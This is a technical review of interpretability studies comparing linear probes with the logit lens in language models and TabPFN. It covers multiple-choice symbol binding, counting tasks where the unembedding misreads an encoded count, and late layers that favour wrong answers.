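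Those directions also differ from the ones the lens uses. Park and colleagues measured the mean principal angle between the space spanned by the prediction probe's weights and the space spanned by the rows of W_U for the option symbols. This angle is 0° when the spaces coincide and 90° when they are perpendicular. In the early and middle layers, it was close to that between random spaces, about 89°. It fell to between 65° and 70° at the layers where they applied KAPPA. They had picked these layers from those where the prediction probe was right on more than 85% of validation questions. So even when a probe can predict what the model will choose, most of its weight may lie outside the directions that rank the options in the lens.

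Park and colleagues conclude that KAPPA does not work mainly by raising the logit of a letter directly. The angle alone leaves some doubt, because the cosine of 70° is 0.34. About a third of a shift along such a direction therefore also points along the symbols' rows, and KAPPA's shifts are large. Transferring probes between benchmarks gives better evidence. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, with options numbered 1 to 4, raised agreement between Llama and the knowledge probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, where the options were lettered A to C. Raising the logit of "3" would not help a model that has to answer "C". However, many other transfers had little effect.

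Park and colleagues did not run the lens at those layers, so their results don't show how often it would have been right. The angles make a misreading plausible, but a moderate cosine can be enough for good accuracy if the signal is strong, as the simple signal-and-noise model in the previous section showed.

### The lens and the model's own mistakes

At the last layer, the logit lens always gives the model's choice, because it is the same computation as the model's output step. When the model is wrong, the lens is therefore wrong too. A probe may still get the question right, because it is trained to predict the correct option rather than the one the model chooses.

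Gaps of this kind can be very large. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assigned a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with hundreds of filler tokens after each. The model then had to give the word for KEY1. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong word. On those errors, a linear probe on the last layer identified the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% for guessing among roughly 50 candidates. The logit lens would have scored 0% on the same questions, because at the last layer it gives the model's own output, and a lens that predicted that output more accurately would have done no better.

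Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found both the model's answer and the correct answer in one vector. They asked Gemma 2 2B to add three-digit numbers and trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. They selected the questions so that the model was right on about half of them. In the last few of the 26 layers, the best probes of both kinds exceeded 90% accuracy. A probe that only recovered the model's answer would have predicted the true digit correctly about half the time. To reach 90%, the best probe for the true digit must have been right on at least about 80% of the questions that the model got wrong.

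A probe that recovers a sum might be doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where small nonlinear probes recovered the digits of the numbers to be added with 88% to 100% accuracy. If a probe could add those numbers, probes for the first digit of the sum should also have succeeded at layer 5, but they succeeded only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that the later vectors contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe refines.

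*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) compares a probe on Qwen3.5-9B with the logits of the answer labels at the same position, in a task where guessing gives 33%. The probe was right 97% of the time on familiar material and 83% on questions with unfamiliar wording, about 25 points better than the label logits. The paper calls the mismatch "geometric rather than representational", because the vector encodes the correct answer along a direction that the output matrix does not read. This may explain why the model fails. But if the label logits are the model's own final ones, they define its choice among the labels, so the 25-point gap does not show that the lens misreports that choice.

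The lens can also find the correct answer at a middle layer when the model's final output is wrong. *Overthinking the Truth* reports that, for prompts containing examples with false labels, the lens's predictions from intermediate layers were more accurate than the final output. This was because a few attention heads in later layers copied the false labels, and removing five of these heads recovered a large part of the lost accuracy. In this case, the shift from a correct reading to a wrong one accurately reflects a change in the model's prediction across layers.

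### Separating a misreading from a different answer

A researcher can tell the two kinds of gap apart by scoring both the logit lens and the probe against the model's choice and against the correct answer. The table below does this for an invented test of 100 four-option questions, 60 of which the model answers correctly. Each cell gives the number of questions on which the tool picks the option named in that row, first at a middle layer and then at the last layer. The probe in the upper row is trained on the model's choices, and the one in the lower row on the correct answers.

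| Option | Trained probe | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 85, then 98 | 40, then 100 |
| Correct | 75, then 75 | 35, then 60 |

In the upper row, both tools are tested on the model's choice, so the 45-question gap at the middle layer cannot come from the model's mistakes. A probe can already predict the choice from the vector, but the choice is not yet in a form that W_U can decode. This gap closes by the last layer. The lower row still has a gap of 15 questions there, which comes entirely from questions on which the model chose a wrong option. Researchers usually compare a probe for the correct option with the lens's accuracy, which uses only the lower row. At the middle layer, that row's gap of 40 questions combines the effects of the model's mistakes and of information that W_U cannot yet decode.

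A good score in the upper left cell does not prove that the model has already made its choice, because the probe might predict the choice from features of the question that only later layers turn into an answer. The upper row rules out one explanation of the gap, that there are two different answers, but leaves others open.

Researchers without a prediction probe can compare the logit lens with the correct-option probe on only the 60 questions that the model gets right. The model's chosen option is the correct one on these questions, so a difference between the two options can't explain any gap between the tools. These questions are probably easier than average, though, and both tools may detect the answer at earlier layers than on the full set.

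On questions the model gets wrong, the baseline for a probe should be 33% rather than 25%, because a probe could detect the model's choice, avoid it and guess among the other three options. Park and colleagues' results for Llama on TruthfulQA exceed this baseline. The model was wrong on 43.3% of the questions, and the probe's net gain was 19.6 points, so the probe must have been right on at least 45% of the model's errors. The two disagreed on 37.9% of the questions, which caps the figure at about 66%. On this benchmark, then, a probe can decode the correct option from many vectors that lead to a wrong answer.

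The model's mistakes probably explain little of the gap on ordinary knowledge questions. On ARC-Challenge, Llama and its knowledge probe picked the same option 98% of the time, so the two rows of the table would be almost identical at the layers that Park and colleagues used. This is reassuring for studies like Wong and colleagues', which used the easier ARC questions to examine when a model binds an option to its letter. A comparison based only on correct answers would be much harder to interpret on TruthfulQA or BBQ.

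Filling all four cells would take little extra work, since both tools can use the same stored vectors. Park and colleagues measured both probes but not the lens at intermediate layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measured the lens at those layers but neither probe. They scored the lens against the correct answer and also ordered the options by their rank in the model's final output, so the model's eventual choice can be traced back through the layers.

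## Lettered options in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B: the option is chosen before its letter appears

To answer a question with lettered options, a language model has to work out which option is right and output the letter beside it. Researchers call the step from option to letter "symbol binding". A logit lens that compares the letters A to D at the answer position can show only the result of this step.

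A model can be capable of identifying the text of the correct option but not its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and scored them by both the letter and the option text they favoured. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 32% of the time by text but only 26% by letter, barely better than guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model reached 65% by text and 68% by letter. It was also the only one of three models to beat guessing on questions that needed no knowledge and only required finding the option that matched a given token.

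When the letters are reassigned, models keep the same option more often than the same letter. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) tested this on 18 models. Across 43,182 pairs of answers, the models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter 19% of the time. The new letters changed the chosen option in 43% of pairs, so the letters also have some influence.

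### Earlier searches at the last token

Lieberum and colleagues traced the answer through the 80 layers of Chinchilla 70B by following its attention heads, the parallel attention units within each layer. A "content gatherer" head in layer 24 carries information from the text of the right option to the last token of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to find the matching letter earlier in the prompt and raise its logit. The strongest of these is in layer 40, 16 layers after the content gatherer, though the evidence for the content gatherers was preliminary.

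In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) combined the logit lens with activation patching in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Olmo 7B. Besides two standard benchmarks, they used questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", so that the model only has to find the letter. For the patching, they ran the same question twice, with the right option first in one run and second in the other. They copied the last token's vector at a single layer from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed from "A" to "B". One to three layers, mainly their attention, accounted for the change. Wiegreffe and colleagues call these middle layers, although in Olmo the decisive one was layer 24 of 32.

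In the lens readings for Olmo, the right letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. The last token's vector therefore determined the answer two to five layers before these rises. Both methods used the vector at the same token, so a difference in token position does not explain the delay. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a couple more layers to turn what the vector encodes into a higher score for the letter. This is good evidence that the lens can show the answer late even at the right token, but only by a few layers and only near the end of the network.

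Unfamiliar labels made the answer appear later. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the lens first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right symbol at layer 29. Patching showed the same delay. Layer 29 was also decisive when Wiegreffe and colleagues copied vectors from a lettered question into a numbered one with the right option in the same position. In a footnote, they suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

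Results from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fit this suggestion. When the options had letters, the lens on Qwen3-4B was right on 70% of questions at layer 25 and 72% at the last layer. When the same 100 questions had Roman numerals instead, it was right on 57% at layer 25 and 77% at the last layer. The later layers seem to contribute more to the answer when the labels are unusual. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also acknowledge that checking only the tokens A to D would miss other forms of the answer, such as "b" or "second".

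### A score for each option

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured only the last token, while Wong and colleagues looked earlier in the prompt, at the options themselves. In their prompts, a line break follows each option, and the vector there can contain information from the question and every option so far, but nothing later. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict from this vector whether the option just before it was the winner. They describe the label sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the one the model will choose, which are usually the same on easy questions.

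The probe scores each of the four options separately, and the highest-scoring option counts as its answer. On ARC-Easy questions outside the training set, the probe did poorly in the early layers of both models, improved through the middle layers and remained strong in the late ones. The first option's score cannot come from comparing it with the others, since the vector after "(A) dog" contains nothing about the hen, so it must be closer to a rating of how well that option fits the question.

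Wong and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 100 colour-copying questions, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" They adapted these from Wiegreffe and colleagues' colour questions, replacing the objects' names so that the model could not rely on stored facts about bananas, for example. The probes picked the right option every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama, which has 28 layers, and in layers 20 to 35 of Qwen, which has 36.

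A probe that had learned only the vocabulary of school science would not have produced this result. But the colour task has a shortcut, because the right option is the only one whose word appears in the question. A direction that tracked how closely an option relates to the question would do as well as one that tracked correctness. The perfect scores also begin about two-fifths of the way through Llama and just past the middle of Qwen, so they are not evidence about the earliest layers.

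The models also seem to store information about earlier options as they process the list. Wong and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. On the colour questions, the vectors at each option letter separated according to whether the previous option was correct. For example, the vectors at the letter C differed depending on whether B was correct. By the end of the list, a model could therefore have enough information to identify the correct option.

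### The letter-permutation test

To look for such a winner, Wong and colleagues trained probes with four labels on vectors from the line break after the last option and from the answer prefix, "Answer: (". At the line break, the probes succeeded in intermediate layers, but in the answer prefix they stayed weak until later layers. With ordinary lettering, though, a successful probe could be detecting either the winner's position or its letter.

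Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters in the test questions while leaving the option texts in order. The questions used to train the probes kept their ordinary letters.

```
Ordinary letters          Shuffled letters
(A) dog                   (C) dog
(B) horse                 (A) horse
(C) hen                   (D) hen
(D) cow                   (B) cow

right position: third     right position: third
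right letter:   C         right letter:   D
```

The language model reads the shuffled question, and the probe classifies the new vectors with its original weights. Suppose the probe returns its third label, which in training meant both "third" and "C". This is the right position but the wrong letter, because the model now has to output "D". Wong and colleagues scored the predictions both as positions and as letters.

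A random shuffle leaves the right option with its old letter one time in four. An otherwise perfect probe would therefore get the following scores:

| What the probe detects | Accuracy scored by position | Accuracy scored by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the winner | 100% | 25% |
| Letter of the winner | 25% | 100% |

At the line break after the last option, accuracy by position stayed high in the middle layers, while accuracy by letter collapsed at every layer. At the answer prefix, accuracy by letter rose late and came close to 100%, while accuracy by position collapsed near the point where the model outputs its answer. The probes thus detected the chosen option first by its position in the list and later, at different tokens, by its letter. The early signal is unlikely to be the option's text, since the probe has only four labels and the text at each position changes from question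 to question.

The test shows whether the probes relied on position or letter, but the other signal may also have been present. Position and letter always matched in the training questions, so a probe would have used whichever was easier to separate. A probe trained on shuffled questions might still detect the chosen option's letter at the line break.

If the logit lens shows nothing at the answer position in the middle layers, that may be accurate for that vector, since the probes found little there either. Applying the lens at the earlier line break would probably not help, because it would still compare the four letters, while the detectable signal is a position.

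### Editing the signals that the probes detect

Wong and colleagues next tested whether the models use these signals. They paired each question with an altered version in which the right option had swapped either its letter or its text with another option. In both cases, the correct letter changes. While the model processed the altered question, they replaced only the part of a vector that the probe reads, using the value from the original question:

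```
h_new = h_altered + P · (h_original − h_altered)
```

The matrix P keeps only the component along the probe's directions. The score measures how far the edit moved the logit of the original letter back toward its value on the original question. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, 1 means it restored the logit completely, and a score above 1 means it overshot.

For the four-way probes, the edit had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply at the opening bracket, the last token of the prompt, where some scores exceeded 1. Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal after the last option does not by itself determine the letter the model outputs.

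These edits are a fair test of a position signal only when two options swap texts, because the right option then moves and the signal should differ. If the options swap letters instead, the right one stays in the same place, so a signal meaning "third" is identical in both versions and replacing it should do nothing. The edit had a negligible effect even when the texts were swapped, which is the stronger reason to doubt that the models take their answer from this signal. They may use a related signal along directions that the probe does not read, or they may go back to the individual options.

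Edits to the per-option signal support the second possibility. Here the probe has just one direction, and Wong and colleagues edited it at the line breaks after the two swapped options. They matched options between the two versions either by text, so that the value from "hen" goes to "hen" whatever its letter is now, or by letter, so that the value from option C goes to option C whatever its text is now. The table gives the scores for both methods and for replacing the whole vector.

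| Swapped | Matched by | Llama, probe direction | Llama, whole vector | Qwen, probe direction | Qwen, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts | Text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Editing the single direction moved the answer only when the options were matched by letter. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is tied to the letter, but a score for correctness alone would give the same pattern. "Hen" is correct in both versions and so scores high in both, which means that matching by text replaces one high score with another. Matching by letter gives the high score to the wrong text now at C and the low score to "hen". If the model outputs the letter of the highest-scoring option, its answer should return to "C", and it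 mostly does.

These edits are therefore better evidence that the models use a score for each option than that the score is linked to a letter. The effect in Qwen is about half as large as in Llama, so other directions probably matter too. The results for one direction and for the four-way probes are hard to compare directly because the edits change different numbers of directions. Wong and colleagues warn against treating a difference in success as proof that the model uses one signal and ignores the other.

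In the first row, the right option has the same text and place in both versions, and only its letter differs. The whole-vector scores show that replacing the vectors after the swapped options brought back the original letter completely in Llama and mostly in Qwen. The vector after an option must therefore carry information about that option's letter. The letter of the winning option emerges late, at the end of the prompt.

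### Where the model compares the options

If the last token can take information directly from each option, the model doesn't need a combined signal after the last option. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) found attention heads that work this way. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and the dot product of the two helps determine how much information the head copies from that earlier token. They compared the query at the last token with the key at the line break after each option, leaving out the adjustment for distance between tokens, and took the option with the largest dot product as the head's choice.

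In Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent heads were in layers 12 to 21 of 32. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, a single head was right on 64.0% of questions, while the letters the model favoured were right on 39.2%. Tulchinskii and colleagues had selected that head using the correct answers to 5% of the questions. Setting the outputs of all such heads to zero reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance. The middle layers can thus compare the options at the last token through the match between queries and keys, which a lens applied to the residual stream would not show.

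In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that models then use the chosen option's position to look up its letter. They combined two prompts that differed in both the position of the right option and the letters on offer. Suppose the first prompt uses the letters A to D and its third option is right, while the second uses P to S and its first option is right. Copying only the chosen option's position from the second prompt into the first should make the model output "A", while copying the option's letter should make it output "P".

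To find the position signal, Mueller and colleagues trained a method to choose the 16 directions whose replacement best produced the expected letter. At the best layer on ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 gave the expected letter 88% of the time and Llama 3.1 did so 84% of the time. These averages also include prompts that differed in only the position or only the letters. In Gemma, the position signal appeared in the middle layers, first at the letter of the right option and then at the last token. This is more direct evidence than the four-way probes provide that the model uses a position signal, but it comes from other models and covers only questions they answered correctly.

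A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that scores stored at the options cannot be the whole mechanism. Some options have no score of their own. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the value of "rock" depends on an option that comes later. And if a prompt lists the options before the question, the model cannot judge any of them at their line breaks. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answered 92% of ARC-Easy questions correctly in this format, compared with 99% when the question came first.

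The post's author found that nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the right letter in both formats. This was also true of two smaller Llama models on simpler tasks. The overlap suggests that the last steps do not depend on a score already computed at each option. But the author measured only the heads' direct contributions to the logits, and the same heads could receive their information from different earlier steps. Smaller models may rely more on scoring the options as they read. When the options came first, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 92% to 55% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 98% to 86% for the base 70B model.

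### The missing comparison with the lens

Wong and colleagues did not run the logit lens alongside their probes, so their results do not show how many layers apart the two methods detect the answer. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* includes such a comparison, but for a different model and without a test that separates position from letter. A full comparison would apply both methods at the line break and at the answer position, and check the lens's output for the option's text as well as its letter.

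The study also covers only two fairly small models, one prompt format and two sets of questions. The layer at which a probe begins to succeed may depend partly on how many questions it was trained on. Neither model's per-option probes did well in the earliest layers, so the evidence that the models identify the right option before its letter appears comes from the middle layers.

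## Counting in Qwen3-8B: accurate probes and poor logit-lens readings

Garcia's study of counting, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, makes the comparison that the multiple-choice experiments lack by applying linear probes and the logit lens to the same vectors in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Garcia also measured the angle between the direction that encodes a count and the digit rows of W_U. The probes were accurate from the first few layers on. The lens readings were poor at every layer, but the model's own answers were also poor, which complicates the comparison.

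### Two places to read the count

Each of the 4,320 prompts contains a passage about several kinds of things and asks how many there are of one kind, such as cats. Garcia read the residual stream in two ways. One reading averages the vectors at all mentions of the counted thing. The other uses the last token of the prompt. The probes are regressions, which return a number instead of choosing a label, and their score is R², the share of the variance in the true counts that the predictions explain:

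```
R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true counts)
```

Probes on the averaged vector had an R² of 0.977 at layer 0 and 0.997 at the best layer. The logit lens on the same vector gave the right digit at most 23.4% of the time, at layer 21. At the last token, the lens began to improve only at layer 22. Its accuracy there peaked at 41.6% at layer 26 and ended at 38.6%.

The averaged reading is hard to interpret. At a mention of "cats" in the passage, the model has to predict the next word of the passage, so it has no reason to hold the number of cats in output form there. The average is also a vector that the model never computes, and taking it may itself reveal the count. Suppose the vector at the first mention contains the number 1, the vector at the second contains 2, and so on. Only the last of the n mentions then contains the total, but the average is

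```
(1 + 2 + ... + n) / n = (n + 1) / 2
```

and a linear probe can recover n from that.

Neither problem affects the last token, where R² was at least 0.99 from layer 2 onwards. The count was therefore linearly decodable there about 20 layers before the lens began to show it. Some of the lens's errors reflect the model's wrong answers, but these cannot explain the whole delay. Even on prompts that the model answered correctly, the lens gave the right digit at an average of only 15.5 of the 36 layers.

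### R² is not accuracy

The table below converts R² into accuracy, the share of predictions that round to the right count, because an R² of 0.977 doesn't mean 97.7% accuracy. The conversion assumes that counts from 1 to 9 are equally common and that the errors follow a normal distribution.

| R² | Typical error | Rounds to the right count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 0.14 | over 99.9% |
| 0.977 | 0.39 | about 80% |
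| 0.90 | 0.82 | about 46% |

Rounding the probe's predictions allows a fair comparison with the lens. Garcia reports that a layer-2 probe at the last token, with an R² of 0.993, is 96.0% accurate after rounding, far above the lens's best result of 41.6%. Part of the lens's shortfall comes from large counts. The lens reached about 73% on counts of 1 to 3 but never exceeded about 10% on counts of 12, which Qwen3 has to write as two tokens.

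R² also depends on the range of counts. At layer 0, it fell to 0.664 on easy items. If the easy items have counts of 1 to 3, their variance is only a tenth of the variance for 1 to 9. The same average squared error that gives an R² of 0.977 on the full range would then give 0.77 on the easy items, so the narrower range accounts for most of the drop. The rest of the drop suggests that the layer-0 probe is slightly worse at telling 2 from 3 than its overall score implies. Either a rough measure of quantity or an exact count would produce this pattern, so the evidence for early encoding is much stronger at layer 2 than at layer 0.

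Other studies avoid the problem of scale by comparing accuracies at the last layer. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models how many words were in a bracketed list of 3 to 15 words, in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. The models were right 30% to 89% of the time, while rounded predictions from linear probes at the answer position were right 92% to 98% of the time. When a model answered wrongly, its probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. *RepProbe* (2026) reports a similar advantage for video models that count repeated actions, using a 20-label probe on the vector from which the model produces its answer.

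The probes could predict counts missing from the middle of their training range but not counts beyond it, so these results do not mean that the vectors contain a number scale that works for any count. A probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on lists of 3 to 10 words predicted about 10 for every longer list and was never right. When they instead left out one length between 11 and 14, a probe still got more than 70% of the lists of that length right.

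### The angle between the count and the digits

To test whether the count lies along a direction that has little effect on W_U's output, Garcia computed the cosine between the probe's weight vector and the rows of W_U for number tokens. The cosines were at most 0.032 at any layer and averaged 0.016, about what random directions would give. At the last token they were at most 0.014.

A simplified calculation shows why such small cosines would prevent the model from giving the right count. Suppose that each additional cat shifts the final vector by the same amount c. Leaving out normalisation, the logit of digit k then depends on the count n as follows:

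```
logit(k) = a_k + b_k · n,    where b_k = u_k · c
```

Here u_k is the digit's row in W_U, and a_k comes from the rest of the vector. For each digit to have the highest logit at its own count, larger digits need larger slopes b_k. For example, b_k = k and a_k = −k²/2 would work. At a count of 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 then get logits of 4, 4.5 and 4. If c is orthogonal to every digit's row, all the slopes are zero and the same digit has the highest logit at every count.

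The measured cosines do not quite establish this, because a probe's weights need not point in the direction the vector moves as the count rises. Suppose one coordinate of a vector is the count plus some noise, and another is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), but the count moves the vector along (1, 0). An output row of (1, 1) would be orthogonal to the probe's weights and still respond to the count.

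Garcia also found the count direction in two other ways. The difference between the average vectors for different counts had a cosine of 0.038 with the digit rows, and the main direction of variation had a cosine of 0.040. Garcia calls both near random, but they are about three times the random level of 0.013. They are still well below the roughly 0.1 that Garcia measured for information the model does output. The misalignment therefore looks real, though less complete than it appears from the probe's weights alone.

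A single direction may not describe counts in every model. In the vision-language models studied in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), a probe that returned one number was unreliable, especially in later layers, but probes with a separate weight vector for each count worked well. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, independently supports the main finding. They found that digit directions in W_U were orthogonal to the count directions, and adjusting W_U restored single-digit counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models.

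### Repairing the output rows or the earlier layers

Garcia tested the diagnosis by retraining only the nine rows of W_U for the digits 1 to 9 (36,864 numbers). If the final vector already contains the count, the retrained rows should recover it. The table gives the results with only the nine digits as candidate outputs. The probe column gives the accuracy of a separate regression whose predictions are rounded.

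| Task | Original model | Nine rows retrained | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting things in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Counting letters | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| List length | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The large gains show that the final vector contained more information about the count than the original rows extracted. They are less independent of the probe results than they may appear, because nine rows trained on labelled counts are a nine-label linear probe without constants, applied to the last layer. Their success confirms that the count is linearly decodable there, but it would have done so whatever the angle between the count and the original rows. Retraining nine rows for other tokens brought no improvement, but this control is weak because the scoring ignores all tokens except digits.

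For counting things in a passage, the nine retrained rows still fall 38 points short of the probe, and retraining 59 rows instead brought no further gain. One of Garcia's explanations is that nine fixed rows have to work for final vectors that differ greatly between prompts with the same count. These differences make up 84% of the vectors' variance, compared with 56% for list length. This explanation fits better than Garcia's suggestion that other tokens in the vocabulary outcompete the larger digits, because those tokens cannot cause errors when only digits are compared.

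When the model with retrained rows could generate text freely, its accuracy was 0%, mostly because it began with phrases such as "Let's see, I need to count" instead of giving a digit. In one test with a limit of eight tokens, it never produced a digit, while the original model almost always did and was right 25.5% of the time. When Garcia restricted the output to digits, the model with retrained rows was right 59.2% of the time, almost as often as in the table.

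Garcia then left W_U unchanged and adapted the attention layers with LoRA, which adds the product of two small trained matrices to each selected weight matrix. With 7.67 million trained parameters in the query and value weights, the model answered correctly 83.1% of the time in free generation, averaged over a mix of counting, letter-counting and addition prompts. On passage counting, the logit lens's accuracy at layer 35 rose from 9.3% to 71.8%, and the correct digit's median rank in the vocabulary improved from 55,980 to 1.

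The original output matrix, W_U, can therefore produce correct counts if earlier layers place them along directions to which it is sensitive. The problem is a mismatch between W_U and the vectors it receives, so training either W_U or the earlier layers can reduce it. The LoRA result is weaker evidence that the model already encoded the answer, since millions of new weights could improve the counting itself. R² at layer 35 rose from 0.974 to 0.998, so the adapted layers did more than redirect an unchanged signal.

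Garcia ran a further comparison to show that the query and value weights were uniquely the right target for adaptation, but writes that it "showed the opposite". Adapting only the feed-forward networks gave 96.0% accuracy in generation, against 63.5% for the query and value weights in the same single-run test. Yet the correct digit ranked only 3,384th in the logit lens after the feed-forward change. The model outputs the correct digit 96% of the time and must rank it first whenever it does, so this reading must come from an earlier layer or an earlier token. Garcia interprets the low rank as a sign that the feed-forward networks improve counting in a different way. It could equally be another case in which the lens doesn't show an answer that the model goes on to give.

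### Why the result may not transfer to multiple choice

Garcia found no sign of the same mismatch on the MMLU exam questions. The probe's directions had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the rows for A to D, at least ten times the values for counts. Retraining those rows lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%. Park and colleagues' angles imply similar cosines for the later layers of other models, but the angles they found in earlier layers were close to random.

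Multiple choice and counting may therefore be similar in the earlier layers and differ near the output. For lettered options, later layers align the answer with W_U, and the lens can then read it. In Qwen3-8B, this conversion remains incomplete for counts, so the lens and the model both fail. Counting shows that W_U can miss almost all of an accurate encoding, but we can't infer from it how many layers late the lens will be on a multiple-choice question.

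On 252 school math problems from GSM8K with single-digit answers, the probes found almost no trace of the answer before the model began writing out its steps, and their R² never exceeded 0.016. The model usually needs several written steps to solve such problems. When the logit lens doesn't show the answer before those steps, that is no reason to suspect that the layers encode it.

### Later layers that favour the wrong count

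A wrong count can also result from what the later layers add. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models were right little more than a third of the time. Linear probes at the word's last token exceeded 80% accuracy in most layers on words held out from their training. At the last token of the prompt, probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information about the count had not reached the answer position.

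Datta and colleagues then used the lens to study prompts that the models answered wrongly. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the count the model eventually gave. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the wrong answer's probability was about 30 percentage points higher at the last layer. On average, the second-to-last feed-forward network contributed about 4 points, the last layer's attention 9 and its feed-forward network 8. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, about 7.5 points, and almost all of it came from the last feed-forward network.

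Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress a correct count that the model has already encoded. The probability gap alone is not good evidence of this. As with answer letters, a layer that makes digits more likely in general can widen the gap without changing the odds between them. If it raised "1" from 4% to 80% and the correct "2" from 1% to 20%, the gap would grow from 3 points to 60. The gap also has to end up positive because they selected prompts that the model answered incorrectly.

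Activation patching gives some evidence of suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues copied the output of one late attention head from a prompt into an altered version of that prompt with a different answer. This reduced the model's preference for the original prompt's correct count, whereas copying the output of a helpful head would have increased it. But they did not test whether removing the suppressing components would make the models count correctly.

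Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, ran a similar test on lists such as "apple" repeated ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" for the ten-word list. A probe recovered the count from layer 1 onwards with an R² above 0.99, but there were only 13 prompts, and the count also determined each prompt's length. In the logit-lens readings, the top number was "12" before layer 14's feed-forward network and "8" after it.

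When Venkatesh set that network's output to zero, the answer changed from "8" to "16" for lists of 12 and 15 words but remained "8" for lists of 9 to 11 words. The network affects the wrong answer, but removing it did not produce the right one. This fits the lens readings. They showed "12" before layer 14 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the network did not replace a correct count already in output form. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing a similar network's output with its average on other lists worked better. It gave the right count for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words but not for 10, 12 or 15.

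In both models, the probe's score remained high after the wrong digit appeared. A later layer can raise the logit of a wrong digit without erasing the direction that encodes the count, so misalignment and late suppression can occur together. Misalignment makes the lens miss a count that the vector contains, but when late suppression replaces "12" with "8", the lens shows a real change in what the model would output.

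### Numerical answers in TabPFN

The logit lens also lags behind probes in TabPFN, a transformer that processes tables instead of text. It predicts missing values from a table's other rows, without further training. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave version 2 of the model tables based on simple formulas, such as z = a · b + c, and asked it to predict z. The model outputs a number, so competing words cannot obscure the answer in the lens reading. This version has 12 layers, according to *When Does Depth Help?* (2026). Linear probes at the answer position recovered z accurately from layer 5, while the logit lens converged on it at about layer 8.

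Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN computes the answer early and spends several more layers converting it into a form that the output step can read. Another of their experiments leaves room for doubt. By layer 5, probes could also recover a, b, c and the product a · b from the same answer position. If one set of weights recovers the product and another recovers c, adding the weights gives a probe for z:

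```
w_1 · h = a · b
w_2 · h = c
(w_1 + w_2) · h = a · b + c = z
```

The probe could therefore perform the final addition itself. In that case, the answer would be linearly decodable at layer 5, but the model might not yet have added the two parts. The lens would correctly show no answer, and the three-layer delay would partly reflect the layers the model needs to add them.

Tests on other tables give mixed evidence about the delay. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that decoders trained separately for each layer of several tabular models gave good predictions at earlier layers, and more reliably, than the original decoder used as a logit lens. But in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), probes on version 2 of TabPFN, tested on 49 classification datasets, stayed near chance through most of the layers, then jumped from 47% to 78% average accuracy between layers 8 and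 9. In the version that predicts numbers, the rise came one layer earlier, at about the depth where Gupta and colleagues found the answer with their lens.

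## Correcting the mismatch with the tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a trained step between an intermediate layer and the unembedding matrix. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and trained it to reproduce the model's final output, so training requires no labelled answers. It gave sensible predictions in models where the logit lens had given almost none. But some of that improvement can come from a term that is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about the answer to a particular question.

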